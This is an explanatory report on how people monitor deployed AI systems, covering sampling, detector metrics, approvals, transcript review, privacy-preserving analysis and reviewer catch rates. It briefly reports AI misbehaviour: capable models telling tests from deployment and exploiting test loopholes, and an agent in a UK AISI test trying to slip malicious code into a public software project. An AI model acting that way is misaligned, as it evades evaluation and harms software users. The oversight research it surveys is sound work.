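# Human monitoring of deployed AI systems: observing interactions, testing outputs and deciding when to intervene

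## What it means for people to monitor a deployed AI system

Human monitoring of a deployed AI system means observing how the system behaves in use, comparing its outputs with a standard, and judging whether action is needed. A system is deployed when it has left the test environment and real people depend on it. An overseer is someone who is assigned to monitor the system and who either has the authority to intervene or can reach a colleague who does. An intervention is any action that changes what the system does or has done, such as correcting or blocking an output, pausing the system, restricting its use, returning to an earlier version, or shutting it down.

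In an invented example, a government agency runs an AI assistant that answers 20,000 enquiries a day about public benefits and replies directly to the people who ask. About 200 answers a day (one in a hundred) are wrong, and about 20 (one in a thousand) are harmful, for instance because they lead someone to miss a deadline for a payment. Staff read 200 answers a day, which takes ten hours at three minutes each. If they pick these at random, they will come across, on average, two wrong answers a day and one harmful answer every five days. Part of monitoring is estimating these error rates, which the agency does not know when it starts.

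### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers commonly test AI systems before release. These tests are useful, but most take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They add that AI outputs typically vary even when the input stays the same. A system that answers a question correctly in a test may therefore give a different answer to the next person who asks it.

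A randomised study of medical advice shows how much worse AI systems can perform in use than in tests. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave ten medical scenarios to three large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots). Working alone from the full text, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Then 1,298 members of the British public worked through the same scenarios, some with help from one of the models and others with whatever they would normally use at home. People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than people without one. Two common substitutes for testing with real users failed to predict these results. Scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to the results with people, and simulated patients, played by another language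 model, did better than the human participants.

In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out facts that the model needed. In one extreme case, two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and the participants were acting out a scenario rather than seeking help for real symptoms, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. A newer model may also be better at asking for missing information. But the benefits assistant has the same problem every day, because an enquirer who does not mention a second income will get an answer for someone without one.

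The gap between performance in testing and in use also appears in AI systems that don't hold conversations. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) pooled 45 studies of AI tools that look for bleeding on CT scans of the head. The share of real bleeds that the tools caught was 7% to 8% lower, in relative terms, in clinical use than in validation studies. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), it has also become more common for the most capable general-purpose models to distinguish a test from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in the test, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

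Test results also become outdated. Suppliers update their models, sometimes with little notice. Users learn what a system is good for and start to ask it other things. The facts a system describes also change. If parliament raises an income limit in April, an assistant that still quotes the March figure is wrong, even though the assistant itself has not changed. Specialists call such shifts "drift", meaning a change over time in a system's inputs, its outputs or the relation between them.

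### In the loop and on the loop

A system has a human in the loop if its actions wait for a person's approval, and a human on the loop if it acts unless a watching person stops it. If an official had to approve every reply from the benefits assistant, at three minutes each, the agency would need 1,000 staff hours a day, or 125 people working eight-hour days. So the assistant replies without waiting for approval, and many wrong answers reach an enquirer before any official could see them.

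People use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to several fields that expected different things of the human. In aviation, the human was there to prevent unintended harm. In debates about autonomous weapons, the human had to authorise consequential actions, while in machine learning, the human's responses were used for further training. An organisation that advertises a human in the loop may mean any of these. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, argues against treating a human in the loop as a safeguard that a system either has or lacks. A person may approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch a stream of actions or inspect the finished product. They see different information in each role, so someone who approves only the plan cannot catch a wrong detail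 in a later step.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) presents an account on which human oversight proper belongs on the loop rather than in it. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) instead distinguish oversight from control. They propose that control operates before or during the system's work and aims to prevent failures. A filter that stops the benefits assistant from quoting any payment rate missing from the official table would be control. In their proposal, oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it works through detection, repair and incentives to improve. It would include a monthly audit of the assistant's past answers.

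The distinction is not always clear. Manheim and Homewood also recognise an "active" form of oversight, in which people watch live and step in, and they concede that one arrangement can fit two descriptions. A factory line with a human quality inspector is either an automated process under oversight or a single system with a human in the loop, depending on where management draws the boundary. Many other writers use "oversight" for the whole activity. Whatever the terminology, Manheim and Homewood require that in every form of oversight somebody be able to detect the failure. A person who only ticks a box does not meet this requirement.

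### The monitoring loop and its three layers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others, describes a framework for how detection leads to action. The framework treats oversight as a control loop. Overseers monitor the system, assess the risk in what they see, and decide whether to intervene. If they do, they observe how the intervention changes the situation, and the loop starts again.

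One example is an AI tool that reads CT scans of the head for bleeding. The tool marks suspect regions and gives each scan a probability score. In the monitoring step, a radiologist compares these marks with the image, the patient's history and earlier scans. Suppose the tool has found nothing but the radiologist sees what looks like a bleed. To assess the risk, the radiologist considers how likely the tool is to be wrong and what would happen to the patient if the hospital acted on its output. The radiologist decides to override the tool, then corrects the report and alerts the surgeons.

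This is oversight in real time, one patient at a time. Gaube and colleagues argue that it usually needs at least two more layers:

- **Systemic oversight** looks across many cases. Senior radiologists and safety staff meet weekly or monthly, or after an incident, and study how often the tool raises an alert, where radiologists override it, and whether anything changed after a software update. They can have the tool recalibrated or retrained, limit it to certain groups of patients, or suspend it.
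- **Compliance oversight** compares the tool's use with regulations and contracts. Compliance officers and regulators work from audits and incident reports, and they can order retraining or withdraw approval.

The layers depend on each other. A radiologist who overrides the tool helps one patient, but only someone who compares that override with forty similar ones can discover that the tool misses bleeds on scans from a new machine. Conversely, the tool can have a good monthly average while failing badly on a rare kind of case, which any radiologist would have noticed. The layers are roles, and one radiologist may use the tool, oversee it and report its faults upwards.

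The framework also helps to locate where oversight breaks down. Monitoring fails if the relevant information never reaches the overseer, or if the overseer misses or misreads it. Intervention requires someone with the authority and skill to act, and an action they can take at that moment. An official who spots a harmful answer about benefits but cannot contact the person who asked has monitored successfully but can do nothing for that person.

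The framework is a planning tool, and the evidence for it comes from some trials in which co-authors filled in its template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. Nobody has yet shown that hospitals or employers who adopt the framework have fewer accidents. The radiology example is also not typical. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) state in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* that AI tools in radiology commonly run without monitoring once hospitals have installed them.

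### What practitioners monitor, and what they lack

NIST AI 800-4 gives the broadest survey of current practice. In it, Rao and colleagues derive six categories of monitoring from a review of 87 papers and three workshops. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held the workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 people from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 participants. The right-hand column below applies each category to the benefits assistant.

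| Category | What it asks | For the benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Are the answers correct under the current rules? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Do replies arrive on time during the Monday rush? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent, and are its outputs of high quality for the people who use it? | Do enquirers understand the answer and know that a machine wrote it? |
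| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? | Can someone trick it into revealing another person's claim? |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and directives? | Does the agency keep the records that the law requires? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do fewer eligible people claim benefits than before? |

An agency could do well on five of these rows and badly on the sixth. For example, a server dashboard will show no fault while the assistant quotes last year's payment rates.

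The central finding is a shortage of trusted methods. Workshop participants described a lack of standards for monitoring and said it was often unclear what to measure and how. Some did not know what to do with an anomaly they had found. Correct answers to compare outputs against are often late, expensive or missing. It was also unclear who should monitor, who may act on a finding, and how often to look; one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Part of the shortage may come from not looking beyond AI, since the paper acknowledges that useful methods may already exist in other fields under other names.

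The document records what practitioners say they lack, but it does not measure how well any monitoring method works. Its workshop quotations come from notes rather than recordings, and its literature search stopped in June 2025. Still, complaints about missing standards appeared in both the workshop and the literature, so they are unlikely to reflect only the views of the workshop participants.

### Four numbers for judging a detector

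Some measures from older fields do apply here. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person or a program looks for signs of trouble among many harmless cases. Four numbers describe how well the person or program does this. Suppose the agency installs a program that flags suspicious answers and tests it on 1,000 answers, 10 of which are wrong.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
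|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Acceptable answers | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

The **base rate** is the share of all cases that contain the error, here 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. The **hit rate** is the share of real errors that the detector catches, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The **false alarm rate** is the share of acceptable cases that the detector flags, here 99 out of 990, or 10%. **Precision** is the share of alerts that are real errors, here 8 out of 107, or about 7%.

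People often mistake the hit rate for the precision. A manager who hears that the program "catches 80% of errors" may expect most of its alerts to be right, when more than nine in ten are wrong. The program is not especially bad. Acceptable answers outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so even a modest false alarm rate produces far more false alerts than true ones. With hit rate *H*, false alarm rate *F* and base rate *b*,

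precision = *Hb* / (*Hb* + *F*(1 − *b*)).

If a change in the rules increases the share of wrong answers to 10%, the same program will catch 80 of 100 errors and raise 90 false alarms among 900 acceptable answers. Its precision will then be 47%, higher than before the change. The same effect occurs with tools that detect bleeding on head scans. Alhasan and colleagues used the accuracy of the tools they reviewed to calculate a precision of roughly 50% to 61% among unselected emergency patients and above 85% in high-risk groups, where more than a third of scans show bleeding.

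A hit rate also means little without the false alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which discusses tests of how well people work with AI, warns that scoring only hits rewards suspicion, and recommends mixing true but surprising statements in with the errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, also records whether the overseer rejected a faulty output for the right reason.

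Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell good from bad from the readiness to raise an alarm. It measures the ability as *d′* = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*), where *H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false alarm rate, and Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. For the agency's program, with rates of 80% and 10%, *d′* is about 2.1. *Beyond Accuracy* explains its measures with a hit rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 58%, which also give a *d′* of about 2.1. An overseer with those rates would be about as good as the agency's program at telling right answers from wrong ones, but much quicker to object. On the agency's 1,000 answers, it would catch practically all 10 errors and reject about 574 good answers. Which of the two serves the agency better depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a needless check.

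## Watching interactions: live supervision, approvals and sampled review

Hit rates and false alarm rates describe how well overseers judge the outputs they see. The way overseers observe the system affects which outputs they see and how soon. They can watch it live, approve each action before it happens, read transcripts afterwards, or follow up on user complaints.

### Watching live and approving actions

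Someone who watches a system live sees what it does within seconds and can stop it partway through a task. This works when one person watches one system that works slowly enough to follow, such as a programmer watching an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a file editor) as it edits a program. It would not work for the benefits assistant, which sends a reply every 4.3 seconds on average, far faster than anyone could read. Rao and colleagues cite a warning by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that people may be unable to keep up with a live system's speed and complexity. A live watcher can also miss patterns that build up over many cases.

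An approver sees a proposed action before it has any effect, so a mistake they catch does no harm. But the system has to wait, and the approver sees only one step at a time. An agent might ask to open a file of claimants' addresses and, ten steps later, to upload a file to an outside website, though each request can look ordinary on its own. Approvers may also stop reading closely after many routine requests, which is called approval fatigue.

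### Do experienced users supervise agents better?

People who use a coding agent tend to move from approving each action to watching as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action but also offers automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

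Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of strategy with experience, from checking each step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting.

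That is plausible, but more interruptions do not necessarily mean better supervision. A user who approves every step can correct the agent by refusing a request, whereas a user who has turned on automatic approval has to interrupt, so the same number of corrections could produce more interruptions. Users also interrupt for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In other cases the user already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their mind about the task.

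Anthropic points to other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The default settings push newcomers towards approving each action, so some of the change may only reflect people adjusting the settings to their preferences. Software is also unusually easy to supervise, because a programmer can run it and see whether it works. The comparison also does not rule out that the experienced group was different from the start, because people who give up on the agent early never reach 750 sessions.

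To find out whether supervision improves, researchers would need to know, for each level of user experience, how many of the agent's actions should have been stopped and what share of them users did stop. The study lacks these figures, so it shows only that supervision changes with experience, which may or may not be an improvement. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is encouraging, but a better agent would produce the same pattern even if people supervised it no better.

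Human involvement may also be less common on harder tasks. Among customers who built their own agents on Claude, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic concludes that requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. The study did not test this conclusion, and Anthropic sells these agents and benefits from less friction. The company also acknowledges that the shift away from approvals may be slower in fields where checking an output takes as much expertise as producing it.

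### Reading transcripts and following up complaints

A transcript records what the user wrote, what the system replied and, for an agent, which actions it took. Reviewers can read it at their own pace, look up the relevant rule and compare several conversations. But they read it hours or weeks later, when the user may already have missed a deadline. The agency can still correct the advice if it knows how to reach the user, and it can prevent the same mistake from recurring.

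A transcript also doesn't show what happens after the conversation ends. Someone who wrongly gave up a claim after reading the reply may leave the same record as someone who claimed successfully. Anthropic had this problem when it looked at agents that trade in financial markets. It could see Claude order a trade but could not tell whether the trade took place or whether the customer's staff reviewed the order first.

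Complaints can reveal failures that nobody was looking for, but they often take time to interpret. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives an example from 2025. On 5 August, a fault began sending about 0.8% of requests for one Claude model to the wrong servers, which made the answers worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of that model's requests went to the wrong servers. Two more faults appeared on 25 and 26 August. Users started to complain that month, but the company struggled to distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late August. Its own tests had missed the decline, partly because the model often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

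*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case from 2026. Anthropic began looking into complaints about Claude Code in early March, but at first neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the faults. A change made on 4 March stayed in place until 7 April, and a bug introduced on 26 March lasted until 10 April. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made it possible to find and fix the problems.

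Those users were well placed to notice that something was wrong, but if the benefits assistant wrongly tells someone they don't qualify, that person may believe it and not complain. The number of complaints is a poor guide to the number of errors, because ten complaints could mean ten wrong answers or a thousand. Drug regulators face the same problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance warns against using the rate of spontaneous reports to work out how common a side effect is.

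### What a reviewer needs to see

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 workshop participants with backgrounds in psychology or computer science to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each, and could see the student's answer, the AI's marks and a sample solution. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. Afterwards they asked for a clear description of their role, insight into what the AI could do and how it reached its marks, a meaningful part in the work, and contact with other overseers. The researchers did not measure whether any of this helps overseers catch more errors.

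Faas and colleagues also draw on an account in which an effective overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (they must not be exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. Of these, the reviewer's display mostly affects knowledge. For the benefits assistant, it should show the whole conversation in the enquirer's own words, the exact reply and the official rule in force that day. For an agent, it should include a log, kept by software other than the agent, of the files changed and messages sent.

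Some of this evidence has to come from outside the system, because the system's own account may repeat its mistake. If an enquirer mentions two part-time jobs and the assistant registers only one, its summary for the reviewer will describe a person with one income, and the wrong reply will look correct. Rao and colleagues report an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. Reviewing everyday answers is easier, but reviewers still need independent evidence to check the system's account against.

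### What 200 random answers can show

Suppose that the agency's staff pick 200 of the day's answers at random. If each answer has a probability *p* of being harmful, the chance that *n* answers include at least one harmful one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 200, this comes to 18%. On about four days in five, the staff will find no harmful answers, even though the assistant gives about 20 a day. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, they need to read *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), or 2,995 answers.

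This assumes that reviewers recognise every harm they read. Vets checking a herd for disease have the same problem with imperfect tests. *Scientific Opinion on the assessment of the control measures*, a European document on foot-and-mouth disease, accounts for this by including the test's sensitivity in the probability of detection. If the agency's reviewers recognise only half of the harmful answers, the effective *p* falls to 0.0005 and the number needed doubles.

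Estimating how often an error occurs takes far more reading than finding one example. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, calculates that a vet needs to test 545 cattle to estimate an infection rate of about 15% to within a fifth of its true value, with 95% confidence. Rarer events require larger samples. The last two rows below apply his formula to the benefits assistant.

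| Aim | Answers to read | Days, at 200 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of finding a 1-in-1,000 harm, if reviewers recognise all harms | 2,995 | 15 |
| The same, if reviewers recognise half | 5,990 | 30 |
| Estimate a 1% error rate to within a fifth | about 9,500 | 48 |
| Estimate a 0.1% harm rate to within a fifth | about 96,000 | 480 |

If the staff find no harmful answers in 200, they can estimate an upper limit on the rate. Medical researchers use the "rule of three": when *n* cases contain no events, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/*n*. Here the limit is 1.5%, or 300 harmful answers a day. If reviewers miss half the harmful answers, it doubles to 3%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises readers of a medical trial with no recorded harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed and for how long.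 If reviewers found no harmful answers for fifteen days, the agency's limit would fall to 0.1%, provided that they recognise every harm and the assistant doesn't change during that time.

Developers of AI models also face this limit. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 trial outputs from a model typically contain no failures of the kind being studied, "but zero is not a rate". It proposes making the failure artificially common, measuring how often it then occurs and calculating the normal rate from that. This method tests a model on a given prompt, and it cannot replace reading what the benefits assistant told real enquirers.

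One harmful answer in a sample of 200 also gives only a rough estimate of how often such answers occur. The observed rate is 0.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 2.8%. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* makes the same point about animal disease: if all tests are negative, vets can conclude with a stated confidence that the infection rate is below a chosen threshold, but one positive test does not show that the rate is above it. The harmful answer may still justify immediate action for the person who received it.

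*Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) lists four things for vets to settle before they try to show that a herd or region is free from a disease: what counts as a case, which population they are studying, over what period, and the lowest infection rate they want to be able to detect. The agency could decide that an answer is harmful if following it would cost someone a payment, and that it wants to detect a rate of 0.1% across all replies in a calendar month. Without a definition of harm, reviewers might call an answer harmful one week and a similar one just clumsy the next.

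The formula also assumes that errors occur independently. In practice they cluster, because one outdated rule makes every answer that relies on it wrong. For samples taken in groups, Stevenson multiplies the number of cases needed by 1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ*, where *b* is the number of cases in each group and *ρ* measures how similar cases in the same group are. If the staff read 20 answers on each of ten topics to save time, and *ρ* is 0.1, the factor is 2.9. Their 200 answers then give about as much information on the overall error rate as 69 independent ones.

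### Random, stratified and risk-targeted samples

A random sample turns up few errors, so staff may want to look where errors are more likely. In a stratified sample, they divide the answers into groups, or strata, and pick at random within each group. Stevenson explains that this gives a more precise estimate than a simple random sample when cases within a group are similar and the groups differ from each other.

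Say that 2,000 of each day's 20,000 answers concern households with several incomes, and that 120 of these are wrong, along with 80 of the other 18,000. If the staff read 100 answers from each group every day for nine days, they will find on average 54 wrong answers in the first group and 4 in the second. That is 58 in 1,800, or 3.2%, more than three times the true rate of 1%, because the staff deliberately read a larger share of the difficult cases.

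They can correct for this because they know each answer's chance of selection. Each answer they read stands for 20 answers in the first group, where the chance was 1 in 20, and for 180 in the second, where it was 1 in 180. The estimate is then 54 × 20 + 4 × 180 = 1,800 wrong answers in nine days, or 200 a day, which matches the true rate of 1%. Statisticians call this method inverse probability weighting. In this example, the stratified sample finds three times as many errors as a simple random one and estimates the overall rate slightly more precisely.

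A risk-targeted sample concentrates on the most suspicious cases. The agency's flagging program, with its hit rate of 80% and false alarm rate of 10%, would flag 2,140 answers a day, of which 160 are wrong. If the staff read 200 of these flagged answers, they would find about 15 errors.

| How the staff choose 200 answers a day | Wrong answers found per day | Can they estimate the overall error rate? |
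|---|---|---|
| At random from all answers | 2 | Yes, directly |
| 100 from each of the two groups | 6.4 | Yes, after weighting |
| At random from flagged answers only | 15 | No |

The last method gives no overall error rate because the other 17,860 answers have no chance of being selected, and weighting cannot correct for that. Those answers contain 40 errors a day. If a new kind of error that the program does not recognise raised that number to 400, the staff would still find 15 errors a day and have no reason to think that anything had changed.

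The agency can avoid this by reserving part of the reading for unflagged answers. If the staff read 150 flagged and 50 unflagged answers a day, they will still find about 11 errors among the flagged ones. They will normally find one error every nine days among the unflagged ones, but about one a day after the new kind of error appears. Daily estimates of the overall rate would be very rough, since each unflagged answer they read represents 357 others, but over several weeks they would average out.

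How much targeting helps also depends on whether reviewers can correct the errors they find. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 720 answers, half of them wrong, and assumed that reviewers could read one in five. Picking at random left 80% of the wrong answers unread. Ranking the answers by how likely they were to be wrong left about 60% unread, close to the best possible. But only about 43 of the errors this ranking selected were of a kind that reviewers could correct directly from the available evidence. When the ranking also accounted for how easy and important each error was to correct, the number rose to about 102.

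But overall, the second ranking also left more serious errors unread than the first did. In one run, it left unread every answer that overstated how widely a finding applied, because such errors are hard to repair. Park and colleagues, who work for a technology company, set the scores for severity and ease of repair themselves and tested no human reviewers. The benefits agency should be wary of a ranking that favours easy corrections, because an answer that is hard to correct can still leave someone without money for rent.

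The agency could also let a model grader (an AI model that judges another system's outputs) assess every answer and have people read only some of them. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes how to combine the two. The estimated error rate is the average, over all answers, of

*m* + (*δ*/*π*)(*y* − *m*),

where *m* is the grader's estimate of the probability that the answer is wrong, *y* is the human verdict (1 for wrong, 0 for acceptable), *π* is the probability that a person reads the answer, and *δ* is 1 if someone did read it and 0 if not. An unread answer counts with the grader's estimate. For an answer that someone has read, the formula adds a weighted correction for the grader's mistake. Because the agency itself sets *π*, the estimate is right on average even if the grader is poor.

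A grader saves little work, however, if its scores are a poor guide to human ratings. In Kim's example, the grader's scores account for 70% of the variation in human ratings, so with 2,000 graded outputs, 65 human ratings are as informative as 200 would be without a grader. The agency's flagging program is much more useful for finding errors than for estimating how many there are. It accounts for only about 5% of the variation, because errors are rare and most of its flags are false alarms. By Kim's formula, using it as the grader would cut the day's random sample from 200 answers to about 190.

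### Privacy limits and aggregate analysis

People tell AI assistants about their health, debts and families, and may not expect an official to read what they wrote. Rao and colleagues list privacy risk as a barrier to monitoring, and note that sharing logs containing personal data without consent may be illegal. Protecting privacy can also delay repairs. During the faults of August 2025, Anthropic's internal rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made it harder to find examples of the faults.

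Reviewers can protect privacy by looking at patterns across many conversations instead of reading them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool of the same name that Anthropic built to do this. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wants. Software groups similar answers, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. Analysts see only the groups. The model is instructed to leave out private details both when it answers the questions and when it summarizes the groups. The tool also discards groups with too few people or conversations, and a last check removes any group whose summary still contains private information. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

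Such analysis can reveal patterns that no reader of single transcripts would notice. Using Clio, Anthropic found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together, and the company removed them. Anthropic relaxes some of the privacy protections for safety work like this. It skips the minimum group size and the last privacy check, can trace results to individual accounts, and allows a few authorised staff to read flagged conversations.

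Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. The sizes of the groups also do not give reliable error rates. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the summaries tend to overstate problems. If the model is asked what went wrong in a conversation and has no option to answer "nothing", it will find a fault in every one. Anthropic advises against using the groups to measure how common a harm is, and says the published accuracy figures apply to the topics of conversations, not to judgements about how the AI behaved.

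Mistakes of this kind are hard to detect when nobody may read the original conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups used the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations each. They first tested their questions on a public set of conversations, where they could check the results. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, where the researchers could not check them. The tool's privacy protections are also not a formal guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz extracted medical details from up to 65% of the artificial chats they targeted in a local copy of the tool.

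For the benefits agency, a tool like Clio could show that hundreds of people are asking about a new rule. Someone would still have to check a sample of the replies against the rule. If the agency lets staff read only the conversations of people who consent, the error rate they find applies only to those people. It could instead draw a random sample from all conversations and remove names and claim numbers before anyone reads them. But if it also removes details of income and household, reviewers won't be able to tell whether the answers were correct.

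## How many errors human reviewers catch, and how to raise that number

A reviewer can approve a wrong answer even with the whole conversation and the correct rule on the screen. The share of errors that people catch varies with the work, and in one large experiment it was only about one in seven.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic began to replace permission requests in its coding agent, Claude Code, with an automated check. The check blocks any action that seems destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company compared this check with human approval. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission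 request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving the request did no damage.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only 6 that the check had let through, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943. The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The check's rate stayed the same.

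Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions. The average is fairly precise (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 16%), but each tester saw only one planted command, so we can't tell whether some testers were much more careful than others. They also worked in a test environment and had nothing to lose by approving the command. Programmers might look harder at a command that could delete their own work. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual.

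Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused. Without that false alarm rate, readers cannot tell whether the testers became worse at recognising danger late in a session or just more willing to click "approve". The company also does not say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared. If it did not, the testers who had already seen 50 requests may have been people who clicked through quickly from the start.

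Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely. The difference could also arise because most commands are harmless and deserve approval, whereas users may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different one. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users chose the mode themselves, and an AI model graded the harm.

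Human review can also succeed. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer recognised it and refused. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

### Declining vigilance and rare errors

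Attention declines during long periods of watching, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in 1948 with a task modelled on radar work. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps and had to report an occasional double step. They missed clearly more double steps after the first half-hour. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers looks similar, but they were working on a coding task, not just watching, so habit may have mattered as much as tiredness.

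Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images resembling baggage X-rays for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who almost never find anything tend to stop searching sooner.

The benefits assistant also gives a wrong answer one time in a hundred. An official who reads 50 answers a day will see, on average, one wrong answer every two working days and one harmful answer every 20. If the agency improves the assistant, its staff may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

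### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it adequately. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military. They explained the bias as a problem of attention. People skip the check most often when they have a lot to think about.

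*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that provides some of the clearest evidence. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
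|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The suggestions did not come from a real AI product, and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to a wrong suggestion from a system they trust, but provides little evidence of how often this happens in hospitals.

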